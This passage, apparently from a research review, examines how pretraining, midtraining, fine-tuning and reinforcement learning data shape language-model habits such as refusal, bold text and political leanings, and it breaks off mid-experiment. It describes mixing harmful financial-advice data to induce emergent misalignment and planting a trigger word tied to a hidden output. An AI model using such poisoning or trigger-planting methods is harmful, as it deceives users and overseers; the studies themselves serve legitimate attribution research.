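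For each behavior, they wrote 100 test questions and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the answers. They ranked the training examples with a language-model judge, a classifier trained on activations, a method similar to Xiao and Aranguri's, and EK-FAC. Then they deleted the top 10% or 25% and retrained the model.

Only refusal responded reliably to targeted deletion. For the other behaviors, it was generally no better than deleting examples at random. The activation classifier's ranking for ethical frameworks appeared to be an exception, but the model retrained after that deletion also behaved like the midtrained model on every other test, so retraining had probably just failed to turn it into an assistant. Rosser and Lee also deleted more and more of the examples that the judge had ranked highest for presenting both sides. The behavior declined, but no faster than it did with random deletions.

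The result for validating feelings is especially surprising because so few examples mention the subject. Only about 0.2% of the data, or 50 examples, combine "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", and about 1.2% contain "feeling". All of these would easily fit in the top 10%. But the judge had instructions to ignore the topic and look for indirect influences such as deference, so its top 10% may have missed some of them. Deleting all 300 or so examples that contain "feeling" would be a simple additional test.

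Rosser and Lee also edited the training documents to remove the asterisks that mark bold text, but the share of the model's answers with bold text did not fall. Bhalla and colleagues did reduce bold text, by leaving the relevant tokens out of DPO training. The two results may be compatible because Bhalla and colleagues tried to undo the increase from DPO and return to the rate after supervised fine-tuning, while Rosser and Lee tried to prevent the model from learning to use bold text during supervised fine-tuning.

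Bhalla and colleagues also found that most of their interventions against one formatting habit, such as bold text, reduced others, such as tables and emojis. Headings and lists in Rosser and Lee's edited data could therefore have encouraged bold text even without any examples of it. Their measure also counts an answer with one bold word the same as an answer full of them, so it would miss a reduction in the amount of bold text per answer.

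### A control with known harmful examples

When deleting examples fails to remove a behavior, the reason may only be that the methods for ranking examples don't work. To test the methods, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. For each method, they deleted the 6,000 examples it selected, retrained the model, and measured how often it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

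| How they chose the deletions | Harmful examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| Random | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Activation method | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Classifier on activations | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 163 | 0% |
| Known source of each example | 0 | 0% |

The judge and the classifier clearly work when a distinct block of data is responsible. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi et al., 2026) likewise found that deleting selected examples could substantially strengthen or weaken emergent misalignment. Both attribution scores and a simple harmfulness score identified influential examples.

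However, the control was much easier than the main experiment because half of its data were harmful, the harmful examples were alike, and the deletions were large enough to remove all of them. Random deletion left about half the harmful examples in place, but the model still gave misaligned answers at three quarters of the original rate. A method that finds only half of the examples responsible for a behavior may therefore leave most of the behavior intact.

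EK-FAC removed slightly more harmful examples than the activation method, but the model trained on the remaining data gave misaligned answers twice as often. Each rate comes from 800 answers, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Some harmful examples may matter much more than others, or the gap may come from random variation between the two training runs. The main experiment's null results for EK-FAC are therefore weaker evidence than those for the judge.

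### Training on code alone

Rosser and Lee also fine-tuned the midtrained model only on coding problems or only on reasoning and science problems. The model trained on code still showed political leanings, which would not be expected if those leanings came from conversations about politics. It also showed most of the other behaviors. Refusal did not increase, but it returned when Rosser and Lee added back the quarter of the data that the judge or the classifier had ranked highest for refusal.

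This makes refusal the best candidate for a behavior taught by supervised fine-tuning. It weakened without the relevant examples, did not appear after training on code, and returned when the examples were included. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an earlier Ai2 post-training recipe, also supports treating refusal as separable from other skills. Removing the safety datasets from the fine-tuning mix lowered the average safety score but left most other skills about the same.

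Another possibility is that the midtrained model already had these behaviors but seldom stayed in the assistant role long enough to show them. It gave a usable answer to only 14.5% of the test questions, compared with 49% for Rosser and Lee's fine-tuned model. Rosser and Lee tried starting the midtrained model's reasoning with "Okay," and, separately, counting only its usable answers. Both adjustments narrowed the gap between the two models, and for some behaviors the gap disappeared.

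| Behavior | Did targeted deletion work? | Did it appear after training on code? | Did the adjustments close the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Yes | No | No |
| Validating feelings | No | Less strongly | Only partly |
| Bold text | No | Less strongly | Only partly |
| The other four | No | Yes | Mostly |

In a further test, Rosser and Lee took an answer from the published Olmo 3 that showed one of the behaviors, cut it off just before the behavior appeared, and had the midtrained model continue it. For most behaviors, the midtrained model continued in the same way. They conclude that fine-tuning taught the model to refuse and to validate feelings, and mostly elicited the other behaviors.

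Validating feelings is the most informative case because the tests gave conflicting results. The midtrained model did not readily validate feelings, which suggests that fine-tuning taught the behavior, yet deleting the top-ranked examples did not remove it. A behavior can therefore persist after such filtering even if fine-tuning taught it, so "hard to filter" does not mean the same thing as "elicited".

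### Spread thinly over the data, or present after midtraining

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for why the deletions failed. Fine-tuning may have taught the behaviors through small contributions from nearly all the examples. Or midtraining may have already given the model one or more assistant personas with these behaviors, which almost any fine-tuning on assistant answers brings out.

Deletion can't easily distinguish a habit that fine-tuning taught from one that was already there and that fine-tuning brought out. Suppose fine-tuning taught the whole habit through 25,000 examples that contribute equally and together raise its log-odds from −2 to 2, which raises its rate from 12% to 88%. Deleting any 10% of them leaves a rate of 83%, and deleting any 25% leaves 73%, so targeted deletion reduces the habit no more than random deletion. The same is true if the habit was already there and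 a few thousand examples of any kind are enough to bring it out.

The results with code fit the persona explanation better, because solutions to programming problems seem unlikely to contain enough political content to teach a political leaning. The other explanation remains possible, because language models wrote most of the answers and may pass on some of their own traits even in text about code.

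Earlier research also found that narrow data can have broad effects. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned base models on a single task, gave them general requests, and measured how often a judge preferred their answers to those of a model fine-tuned on a broad set of instructions. For an early OLMo model, this win rate was 4.7% before fine-tuning, 21.9% after training only on poetry and 30.3% after training only on math word problems. Training on chess games raised it only to 6.3%, so not every kind of data works.

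The developers of that OLMo model did not deliberately put instruction data into its pretraining. A model can therefore acquire some general ability to answer requests without the assistant-like text in Olmo 3's midtraining data. But Hewitt and colleagues measured the quality of answers, not habits such as presenting both sides, so their results don't show where those habits come from.

Rosser and Lee tested the role of midtraining more directly by starting from the pretrained Olmo 3, before midtraining. This model was almost never usable as an assistant, and they had to fine-tune it for four times as long, after which it showed mostly the same behaviors. Targeted deletion worked somewhat better than on the midtrained model, especially for validating feelings when they removed 10% of the data. Training only on narrow data also fell further short of training on the full sample.

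Both differences suggest that midtraining makes these habits easier to bring out and harder to filter. But midtraining can't be the only source, since most of the habits appeared without it. The better results from deletion are hard to interpret, because models that showed less of a behavior were often worse assistants in general. Rosser and Lee repeated the deletions for only two behaviors, so this is weak evidence.

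Their small training run may bias the results toward the persona explanation. The full SFT set has about 90 times as many examples, and the published model gives usable answers to 98% of the test questions, twice the rate of their version. A short run that trains only an adapter may put a model into an assistant's role without teaching it much else. Full fine-tuning might teach some of the habits that the small run only elicited. It could also make deletion even less effective, since a larger dataset contains more examples that can replace the deleted ones.

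### Why failed deletion does not show that pretraining is responsible

If a behavior persists after examples are deleted and the model is retrained, the model did not need those examples to produce it, given the rest of its training. This is little evidence about the effect of the fine-tuning stage as a whole. Rosser and Lee picked behaviors that increased during fine-tuning, so removing all of the fine-tuning would have reduced them, at least as measured by their tests. Training on code alone or on the full sample was enough to produce most of these behaviors, so the examples can substitute for one another. Leave-one-out credit therefore does not capture their combined effect.

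Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) fine-tuned a base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts with answers from a larger Gemini model. The fine-tuned model often produced answers that questioned whether the year was 2026. Deleting the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date had almost no effect on this behavior. But when the team kept those prompts and replaced only the Gemini answers with answers from Olmo 3's training data, the behavior disappeared. The fine-tuning answers were therefore largely responsible for it.

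Deletion leaves the model to generalize from its remaining examples, whereas replacement trains it on examples of different behavior. Google DeepMind concludes that deletion suits behaviors that depend on a few examples, but not those that any large enough part of the data can produce. Replacement has the opposite weakness, since it can suppress a habit that came from pretraining. Its success therefore doesn't prove that the original answers caused the habit.

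Narrower behaviors are more likely to depend on a few examples. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced several odd habits of Tülu 3 to accidental patterns in particular parts of its fine-tuning data. Such habits appear only when a prompt has a certain feature, which makes them better candidates for data-removal experiments than a general tone or political leaning.

Even a narrow behavior can survive the removal of its training data from one stage if another stage also teaches it. Among the preference pairs for Olmo 3, Goodfire found a cluster of fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and the smell kills the fish. Bhalla and colleagues deleted examples of this questionable fan fiction before DPO, but the model still tended to write more of it after DPO. They then found a substantially larger cluster in the SFT data. If they hadn't checked the SFT data,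 they might have attributed the behavior to pretraining.

Researchers would have to change an earlier training stage to establish that it is responsible for a behavior. Rosser and Lee note that Olmo 3's midtraining mix includes data from Tülu 3, which Ai2 also reused for the Dolci SFT set. Repeating midtraining without those conversations, and then fine-tuning on code alone, would test whether they are the source of the habits that appear after fine-tuning on code.

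## Comparing and swapping checkpoints from different stages

The way to study where a behavior comes from that takes the least compute is to test the checkpoints a developer saved between training stages, since this requires no new training. These tests show when a behavior became visible, but not which data made it possible. In the invented example, a developer who tested only the checkpoints before and after fine-tuning would attribute the whole rise to the sympathetic conversations, although most of it also depends on the forum pages.

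### When the test does not suit the base model

A before-and-after comparison also needs a test that works on both checkpoints. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave three base models multiple-choice survey questions about politics, religion and other subjects. The models chose the first option at least 94.9% of the time, regardless of the question. Liu and colleagues concluded that these answers did not reflect opinions and left them out of the analysis.

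A better prompt can greatly change the result of a comparison between checkpoints. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) had base models fix real software bugs by continuing a written log of a programmer's steps. On a sample of 100 bugs, the base version of Qwen3.5-35B fixed 4% when the log was in JSON, a strict data format, and 33% when it combined ordinary text with tags around the commands. On the full benchmark, the base model fixed 34% with the better format, and the post-trained version fixed 49%. Post-training therefore accounts for less than a third of the ability when the base model is given the better format, though it would seem to account for nearly all of it judging by the JSON result.

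Even that estimate is rough, because the base model got three opening steps from another model's attempt and the post-trained model did not. Post-training seems to have made the model more persistent. After a failed test, the base model made another valid edit 32% of the time, compared with 64% for the post-trained model.

A base model may have learned an ability from data its developer added shortly before post-training, rather than from general web text. Qin and colleagues also tested checkpoints from the pretraining of their own 30-billion-parameter model. Its success rate rose from 10% to 27% during the stage that introduced records of agents at work. That stage also trained the model on longer texts, so the records may not explain the whole increase.

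### Several base models, each with several fine-tuning sets

A crossed design, in which researchers fine-tune each of two or more base models on each of two or more datasets, gives stronger evidence. A behavior that depends mainly on the base model should stay about the same when the fine-tuning data change, while one that depends mainly on the fine-tuning data should be similar across base models fine-tuned on the same dataset. The design also shows whether the effect of the fine-tuning data depends on the base model, and it requires no new pretraining because the base models already exist.

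Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used it to study 32 cognitive biases, such as the framing effect, in which irrelevant wording changes a decision. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B on each of two instruction sets, Tulu-2 and Flan, with three random seeds per combination. For most biases, they compared a model's answers to a neutral question with its answers to a version designed to trigger the bias. Scores range from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias and a negative score means the opposite of the usual human bias.

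We picked three biases from their results to illustrate the possible patterns. Each figure is an average over three seeds.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Information bias (seeking useless information) | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.04 | 0.45 |

The framing effect depends on the base model and hardly changes with the fine-tuning data, while loss aversion depends on the fine-tuning data and hardly changes with the base model. Information bias is high only for T5 trained on Flan, which suggests that the base model and the fine-tuning data interact, although the scores for T5 trained on Tulu-2 ranged from −0.38 to 0.38.

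Across all 32 biases, the base model mattered more than the fine-tuning data. Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's bias scores as a point in space and measured the distances between models. Models with the same base were about 11% closer to each other than to models with the other base, compared with about 4% for models with the same fine-tuning data. Only the grouping by base model was statistically significant. When the team used scores for individual scenarios instead of one average per bias, both groupings were significant, but the one by base model was still stronger.

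The crossed design can reverse the conclusion of a before-and-after comparison. One test measures belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is. On logically valid arguments, both base models scored close to zero, while the published fine-tuned versions scored −0.32 for OLMo and 0.50 for T5, so the bias seems to come from fine-tuning. But with the fine-tuning datasets exchanged, the average score stayed negative for OLMo (−0.23) and positive for T5 (0.08). The direction of the bias therefore came from the base model, even though the bias hardly showed before fine-tuning.

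These results suggest that the base model matters more than the choice between these two fine-tuning sets. Itzhak and colleagues conclude more broadly that pretraining is the main source of these biases, but the difference in distances is modest, and OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining data. The same pattern appeared in six models that other groups had built from Llama 2 and Mistral, which have more similar designs, so architecture is a less likely explanation, though still a possible one.

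Chance also strongly affected individual biases. For the endowment effect, the tendency to overvalue what one owns, T5 trained on Flan scored 0.34, −0.37 and −0.51 with the three seeds. With only one run per combination, the researchers could easily have attributed this bias to the wrong source.

### A crossed experiment in which the fine-tuning data dominate

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, found that fine-tuning data strongly influence the opinions a model expresses. They took four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families and fine-tuned each on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions. They then asked the models 550 questions about 11 subjects, such as immigration, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

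On immigration, WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's average probability of giving a neutral answer by 38 points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised it by only 1 point but made supportive answers 15 points more likely. WildChat made the models more neutral on the other subjects too, probably because its answers came from GPT-3.5, which often gave neutral answers.

Bhatia and colleagues also report that later preference optimization rarely changed these opinions, although one of the three methods they tried raised support on climate change by 27 points. They attribute the generally weak effect to common preference datasets, in which the accepted and rejected answers usually express similar opinions, so the model learns little about which opinion to hold. When they built pairs with opposing opinions, preference optimization did change the model's values, which suggests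 that the weak effect was due more to the data than to the method.

The two crossed experiments are compatible because each measures only the differences among the models and datasets it includes. Bhatia and colleagues measured how often answers take sides, and WildChat and Alpaca differ greatly in this respect, whereas neither Tulu-2 nor Flan was designed to teach cognitive biases. A crossed experiment also can't detect the effect of data that all the base models share. If every base model had been trained on the same forum pages, those pages could be necessary for a model to learn to validate feelings, yet the choice of base model would seem to make no difference.

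### Five paths through post-training

Comparing checkpoints within post-training raises the same problem, because each stage starts from the model the previous one produced. Liu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a stage from the effects of earlier ones. They used survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They built training sets in which the share of answers from one group ranged from 0% to 100%, then trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters along five paths that combine SFT, DPO and GRPO. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and learns from how their rewards compare.

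In the first experiment, every stage before the last used balanced data, so the last stage usually began with a roughly neutral model. The researchers measured how far the final model exaggerated the imbalance in the last stage's data. If 70% of the answers in that data were Democratic and the model sided with Democrats 85% of the time, the amplification was 15 points.

In the second experiment, they used one-sided data in the earlier stages to give the model a preference, then looked for a last-stage mixture that would make it neutral again. They started from 11 mixtures for each base model, which gave 33 cases per path. In the SFT-only path, the last stage was a second round of SFT.

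| Path | Average amplification | Cases in which no final mixture restored neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 points | 0 of 33 |
| SFT, DPO | 16.5 points | At most 6 of 33 |
| SFT, GRPO | 8.9 points | At most 6 of 33 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4.4 points | 17 of 33 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 12.9 points | 10 of 33 |

We averaged the amplification figures over the three base models and three pairs of groups, for questions that the training data covered with different wording. The last column is for political party only.

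The order of the stages matters, since the last two paths use the same methods but differ by 8.5 points. The path that ended with DPO and then GRPO amplified its final data least and most often kept the earlier preference. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes the model so confident that it gives the same answer in nearly all its attempts during GRPO, so the rewards hardly differ and the model has little to learn from. A small change after a stage is therefore weak evidence that the stage's data were balanced. The data may have been one-sided but had little effect on that particular model.

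The comparison between methods is less clear. The learning rate was 40 times higher for SFT than for DPO or GRPO, which could explain much of SFT's ability to overwrite a preference. In the three-stage paths, the model had also been through two stages of one-sided data before the last stage, which was meant to undo their effect. The amplification score uses only the model's most likely answer, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. With a score based on all the answer probabilities, amplification was smaller but still present. It mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

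Models with the same final preference can differ in what they inherited from earlier training. In one test on Llama 3.1 8B, Liu and colleagues partly reversed the parameter change from the last stage. Among two-stage models that favored Democratic answers, the reversal switched 59% of those answers to the Republican one if the first stage had taught a Republican preference, but only 1% if both stages had taught a Democratic one. The test itself produces part of this gap, because reversing the last change moves a model back toward its earlier checkpoint. Further fine-tuning on Republican answers avoids this problem, and it also switched more answers in models first taught a Republican preference (37% versus 26%).

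### Accidental patterns that last through later stages

Developers usually assemble SFT data from many smaller datasets, and a model can learn coincidental patterns in the mixture. In the data for Tülu 3, the word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times, 85% of them in a single coding dataset. Murray and colleagues found that the finished model sometimes writes code when a request merely uses formal language. Another dataset has about 250 examples that teach the model to reject false premises, such as a question about when James Watt invented the airplane. The model learned to deny true claims in the same form, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

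To test whether SFT causes such habits, Murray and colleagues retrained models with altered data. Tülu 3 often ends its answers to two-part math problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that appears in more than 100,000 of its training examples. When the researchers removed the phrase from the SFT data, the model never used it, so the habit did not come from pretraining. They reduced the false denials by either removing examples that reject false inventions or adding examples that accept true ones.

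They then followed three other habits, including giving very short answers in Malay and Indonesian, through the published checkpoints from after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. They measured each habit as the difference between responses to prompts with and without its trigger, which helps separate it from general changes in the model's style. The habits grew in some stages and shrank in others, with no clear pattern, but did not disappear. Another habit, writing calls to a math program that the model cannot run, persisted even after reinforcement learning on math, although the habit made answers less accurate.

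A habit may therefore increase during DPO because DPO strengthens what SFT taught, or because of the preference data. The preference data were responsible when OLMo 2 became more willing to answer harmful requests that included formatting instructions. Murray and colleagues did not repeat DPO and reinforcement learning after changing the SFT data, so it is unclear how much of each habit in the finished model fixing the SFT data would remove.

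### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains its knowledge in pretraining, while post-training mainly teaches it the format and style in which to respond. Their main evidence was LIMA, a model that showed strong abilities after fine-tuning on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Later evidence for the hypothesis includes base models that, with a suitable prompt, do much of what an assistant does, as in the software tests.

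The original hypothesis was hard to test because "superficial" had no exact meaning. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) defines a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given level of performance. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that access to a pretrained model makes this program much shorter. For math, translation and instruction following, programs of a few kilobytes could adapt pretrained models to perform well. Strong performance often required a program of megabytes or gigabytes before post-training, but less than a kilobyte after it.

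This supports the idea that pretraining supplies most of the ability, but a short program can still make an important difference. For example, an instruction to refuse all harmful requests takes up far less than a kilobyte. The hypothesis could therefore be true of knowledge and skills even if an assistant's safety depends on fine-tuning data. The hypothesis also predates the long reinforcement learning runs that developers now use to improve reasoning, which may add more than style.

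Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested the hypothesis by comparing models' internal representations with their answers. He asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Simple classifiers could separate the two kinds of text using the models' internal states, but the models' answers often ranked the two kinds backward, and post-training made the answers worse on average. Post-training improved answers about statements containing a negation. The base models' internal states already distinguished true statements from false ones almost perfectly, and post-training corrected several models that had failed to use this information in their answers.

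Laubrock built hybrid models from the lower layers of one checkpoint and the upper layers of another to find where the change occurred. For the authorship question, he could do this with two models that had public checkpoints for each stage. The change came during SFT, and the responsible parameters were in the early layers. He also copied internal states from one checkpoint into another. From the middle layers onward, the change transferred when he copied the states for the words that followed the text, but not when he copied the states for the text itself. Post-training had changed how the model used its representation of the text but left the representation mostly unchanged. This fits the hypothesis, except that the change began early in the network and could make answers much better or worse.

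In a final experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labeled news texts to otherwise identical fine-tuning data. The model became better at recognizing AI writing in newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but its judgments of chat messages were reversed. They matched those of a classifier trained on news using the base model's internal states. The fine-tuning examples taught the model to make the judgment, but its pretraining seems to have determined how it applied that judgment to other kinds of text.

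## Reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training data

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training text, so data from earlier stages affect the result in two ways. They set the parameters the model starts with, and they influence which attempts it writes and therefore which attempts can be rewarded.

Suppose a grading program gives 1 point to any solution of an equation that ends by substituting the answer back in as a check, and 0 to every other solution. Two models train on the same prompts with this reward. The first never checks its answers, while the second does so in 5% of its attempts because its pretraining data included textbooks that demonstrate the check. Every attempt by the first model scores 0, so training has nothing to reinforce, however long it runs. The second model earns points when it checks, so training makes the check slightly more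 likely, and the next batch contains more checks to reward.

To see how quickly this builds up, let a single parameter s be the log-odds of the check and p its probability. The average gradient of the reward is then p(1 − p), and each training step raises s by 0.1 times that amount. The rate reaches 50% after about 250 steps if it starts at 5%, after about 2,100 steps if it starts at 0.5%, and never if it starts at 0%. A before-and-after test of the second model alone would not reveal this dependence on the starting rate.

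### Two derivative terms

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, give a formula that separates the two effects. Write one training step as

θ_new = F(θ, β),

where θ stands for the parameters that the step updates and β for the parameters that generate the attempts. At the start of a round these are the same numbers, but separate names let us differentiate for each role. If an earlier document shifted the parameters by a small amount Δ, the shift after the step is

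Δ_new = (∂F/∂θ) Δ + (∂F/∂β) Δ.

The first term is what the shift would become if the model trained on the original attempts. The second is the effect of the changed attempts. For a gradient step with learning rate η, loss ℓ and average Hessian H,

∂F/∂θ = I − ηH

∂F/∂β = −η · average over attempts x of ∇ℓ(x) ∇log P(x | β)ᵀ.

Unrolled differentiation uses the same factor, I − ηH, for a fixed dataset. The other expression combines each attempt's contribution to the parameter update with the change in the probability of generating that attempt.

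In the equation example, F(s, β) = s + 0.1 · p(β) · (1 − p(s)). Suppose one textbook page raised s slightly during pretraining. The table shows how much of that shift remains after reinforcement learning that starts from a rate of 5%.

| Rate of checking at the end | Original attempts replayed | New attempts sampled |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53% | 526% |
| 90% | 11% | 189% |

The shift shrinks with the original attempts, as it did in the supervised fine-tuning examples, but with new attempts it grows more than fivefold by the time the rate reaches 50%. It then declines, because the model would soon check nearly every answer even without the page. An influence function that treats later data as fixed gives only the middle column, so it can miss most of a pretraining document's effect.

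### Pretraining data and the format that wins

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) tested this dependence by training models from scratch. They pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on math text and up to three sets of worked problems, each with a recognizable format. TinyGSM solutions are Python functions with a fixed name, OpenMathInstruct1 puts code between special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary language. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to grade-school math problems, whatever the format.

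The models came to write almost all their answers in a single format, usually within the first pass over the problems, and this shift coincided with the largest gain in accuracy. The final format was not always the most common one at the start. One small model had been trained on TinyGSM once and OpenMathInstruct1 four times. It began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but ended up writing TinyGSM code. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1, the starting shares were similar and TinyGSM answers were still more accurate, yet the model settled on the OpenMathInstruct1 format and became less accurate overall.

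The prompts and the reward were the same in both runs, so the difference came from pretraining or from chance. A developer who looked only at the formats the base models used would not have predicted it. The final format also depended on model size. With all three sets in pretraining, the 150-million-parameter model settled on TinyGSM code, while the larger model settled on ordinary language, even though that was initially its least common format.

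Zhao and colleagues also tried expert iteration, which collects a model's correct attempts, fine-tunes the original base model on them, then repeats with the new model's attempts. This shifted the formats only mildly. They suspect this is because each round restarts from the base model. That would fit the calculation above, since each restart discards the parameter changes that would otherwise build up.

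### Midtraining that makes the stage work

The same reinforcement learning can succeed on one base model and fail on another. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B identically on math problems. Qwen improved substantially, while Llama improved little and got worse on grade-school problems. Llama typically began its responses with an empty answer box, then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit.

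They then midtrained copies of Llama on 20 billion tokens from different collections of math web pages and repeated the reinforcement learning. The copies' scores differed only slightly before reinforcement learning. Afterward, the copies trained on MegaMath-Web-Pro and an extended version of it had improved a lot, while the copy trained on FineMath-4plus had barely improved and repeated itself like the original Llama. In a longer run, checkpoints at 70 billion and 100 billion tokens scored about the same before reinforcement learning, but the 100-billion-token checkpoint scored higher afterward.

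A 3-billion-parameter Llama matched Qwen2.5-3B after midtraining on 220 billion tokens followed by reinforcement learning. The midtraining alone had raised Llama's score on grade-school math problems from 30% to 56%, and its last stage included long worked solutions, some from other reasoning models. Midtraining therefore taught the model some of the math directly, as well as preparing it to learn from rewards.

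Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, studied how early in pretraining this preparation becomes sufficient. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them math, and started separate reinforcement learning runs from intermediate checkpoints. After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on grade-school problems from about 2% to about 18%. By 10 billion tokens, reinforcement learning alone did as well as supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, although the model had seen no worked solutions in post-training.

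The figures for the earliest checkpoints come from successful runs. At checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some random seeds produced almost no improvement. A successful and a failed run from the 4-billion-token checkpoint had nearly identical reward curves during training, so the failure could not be detected from the reward. One run from an early checkpoint is therefore weak evidence about what the pretraining data made possible.

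Bansal and colleagues compared how two changes to pretraining affected scores on harder competition problems. A model four times as large scored higher both before and after reinforcement learning, but gained no more from it. Adding 10 billion tokens of math-heavy text to the small model's pretraining substantially increased the gain. In terms of the four-way table, the added text interacted with reinforcement learning, while the extra size mostly raised the starting score. The added text also made pretraining a fifth longer, but that alone is unlikely to explain the result.

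*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, a controlled 2025 study, also found that, with the same total compute, midtraining followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on hard problems unlike the training data.

### Abilities the base model lacked

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can add abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Many use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, to study this. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that base models catch up with their trained versions when k is large, which suggests the base models could already find the solutions. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a typical case in which training raised first-attempt accuracy by about two points but lowered pass@64 by about three.

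Bansal and colleagues saw this pattern only when supervised fine-tuning came first. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretraining checkpoint, pass@32 rose along with first-attempt accuracy. They describe this as expanding what the model can do, but pass@32 can also rise because a rare solution becomes more common, as in the equation example. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a pass@32 of 28%, and one that solves it in 5% has a pass@32 of 81%.

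In practice, reinforcement learning often fails to teach solutions that the model very rarely produces beforehand. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on physics problems where a change in conditions makes a familiar formula wrong. The model learned all 10 kinds of problem it had solved in more than 10% of attempts before training, but only 6 of the 32 kinds it had solved in fewer than 0.5%. Neither a different reward nor longer training changed this limit.

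A more informative reward can sometimes help reinforcement learning teach a behavior that the base model rarely produces. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B had about a 0.5% chance of producing a target behavior. Training failed when the reward depended on the complete behavior, but rewarding partial progress raised the rate to nearly 50%. The base model was the same in both cases, so the form of the reward made the difference. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can establish a behavior that the model almost never showed before, although the base model did already produce it occasionally.

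For long solutions, it is hard to tell a rare ability from a new one, because a model that can often do each step may rarely complete them all, as in the analysis by Patel and colleagues. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, therefore argues that whether reinforcement learning elicits an ability or teaches it depends on the base model. Some models can already produce whole solutions, which reinforcement learning makes more likely. Others can perform each step but can't combine the steps, and others can't perform the steps at all. Qu's tests used synthetic tasks and three small models, but the distinction explains why the same training can look like elicitation in one study and teaching in another.

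### Scoring attempts within one round

Influence functions for a fixed dataset don't carry over easily, because deleting an attempt can change every later attempt. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid the problem by considering one round at a time, during which the attempts are fixed. They score an attempt z by

∇fᵀ ∇J(z),

where J(z) is the attempt's contribution to the training objective and f measures the behavior. A positive score means that training on z pushes the model toward the behavior. For f they use either the log-probability of an action or an estimate of how well the model will do, which raises the weight of actions that turned out better than expected.

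The scores are useful for cleaning up training. The most harmful records often had the wrong sign on the estimate of whether an action was better than expected, so training penalized good actions or rewarded bad ones. In simulated games and control tasks, dropping harmful records in each round let the models match ordinary training with 20% to 67% fewer rounds. Dropping them also cut total running time by about a factor of four in an experiment that made a 2.7-billion-parameter language model less toxic. But Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores lack a clear counterfactual meaning, as they don't estimate how the finished model would differ if a record had been missing.

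*RL-IF* extends the scores across rounds. In a simulated moon landing, some records that looked harmful within their own round helped later. Liu and colleagues retrained models without selected records in two simulated walking tasks. Their predictions had rank correlations of 0.19 and 0.22 with the results, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for a method that ignores later rounds. Leaving out the term for changed attempts made almost no difference.

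That last result comes from only two consecutive rounds, and Liu and colleagues' proof that the term stays relatively small assumes that the learning rate falls from round to round. In the equation example, the term adds only 0.45% to an earlier shift in the first step but multiplies that shift by ten over 250 steps. They leave open when the term becomes dominant, though long reinforcement learning runs on language models seem a likely case.

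### Tracing a planted behavior to individual attempts

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, used the BehaviorTrace tools to test attribution on a behavior with a known cause. The goal was for Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". Ten supervised fine-tuning examples introduced the link. During the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement learning steps, a random half of the attempts could earn a large bonus for containing "QZXBT". A good attribution method should identify the attempts that earned the bonus.

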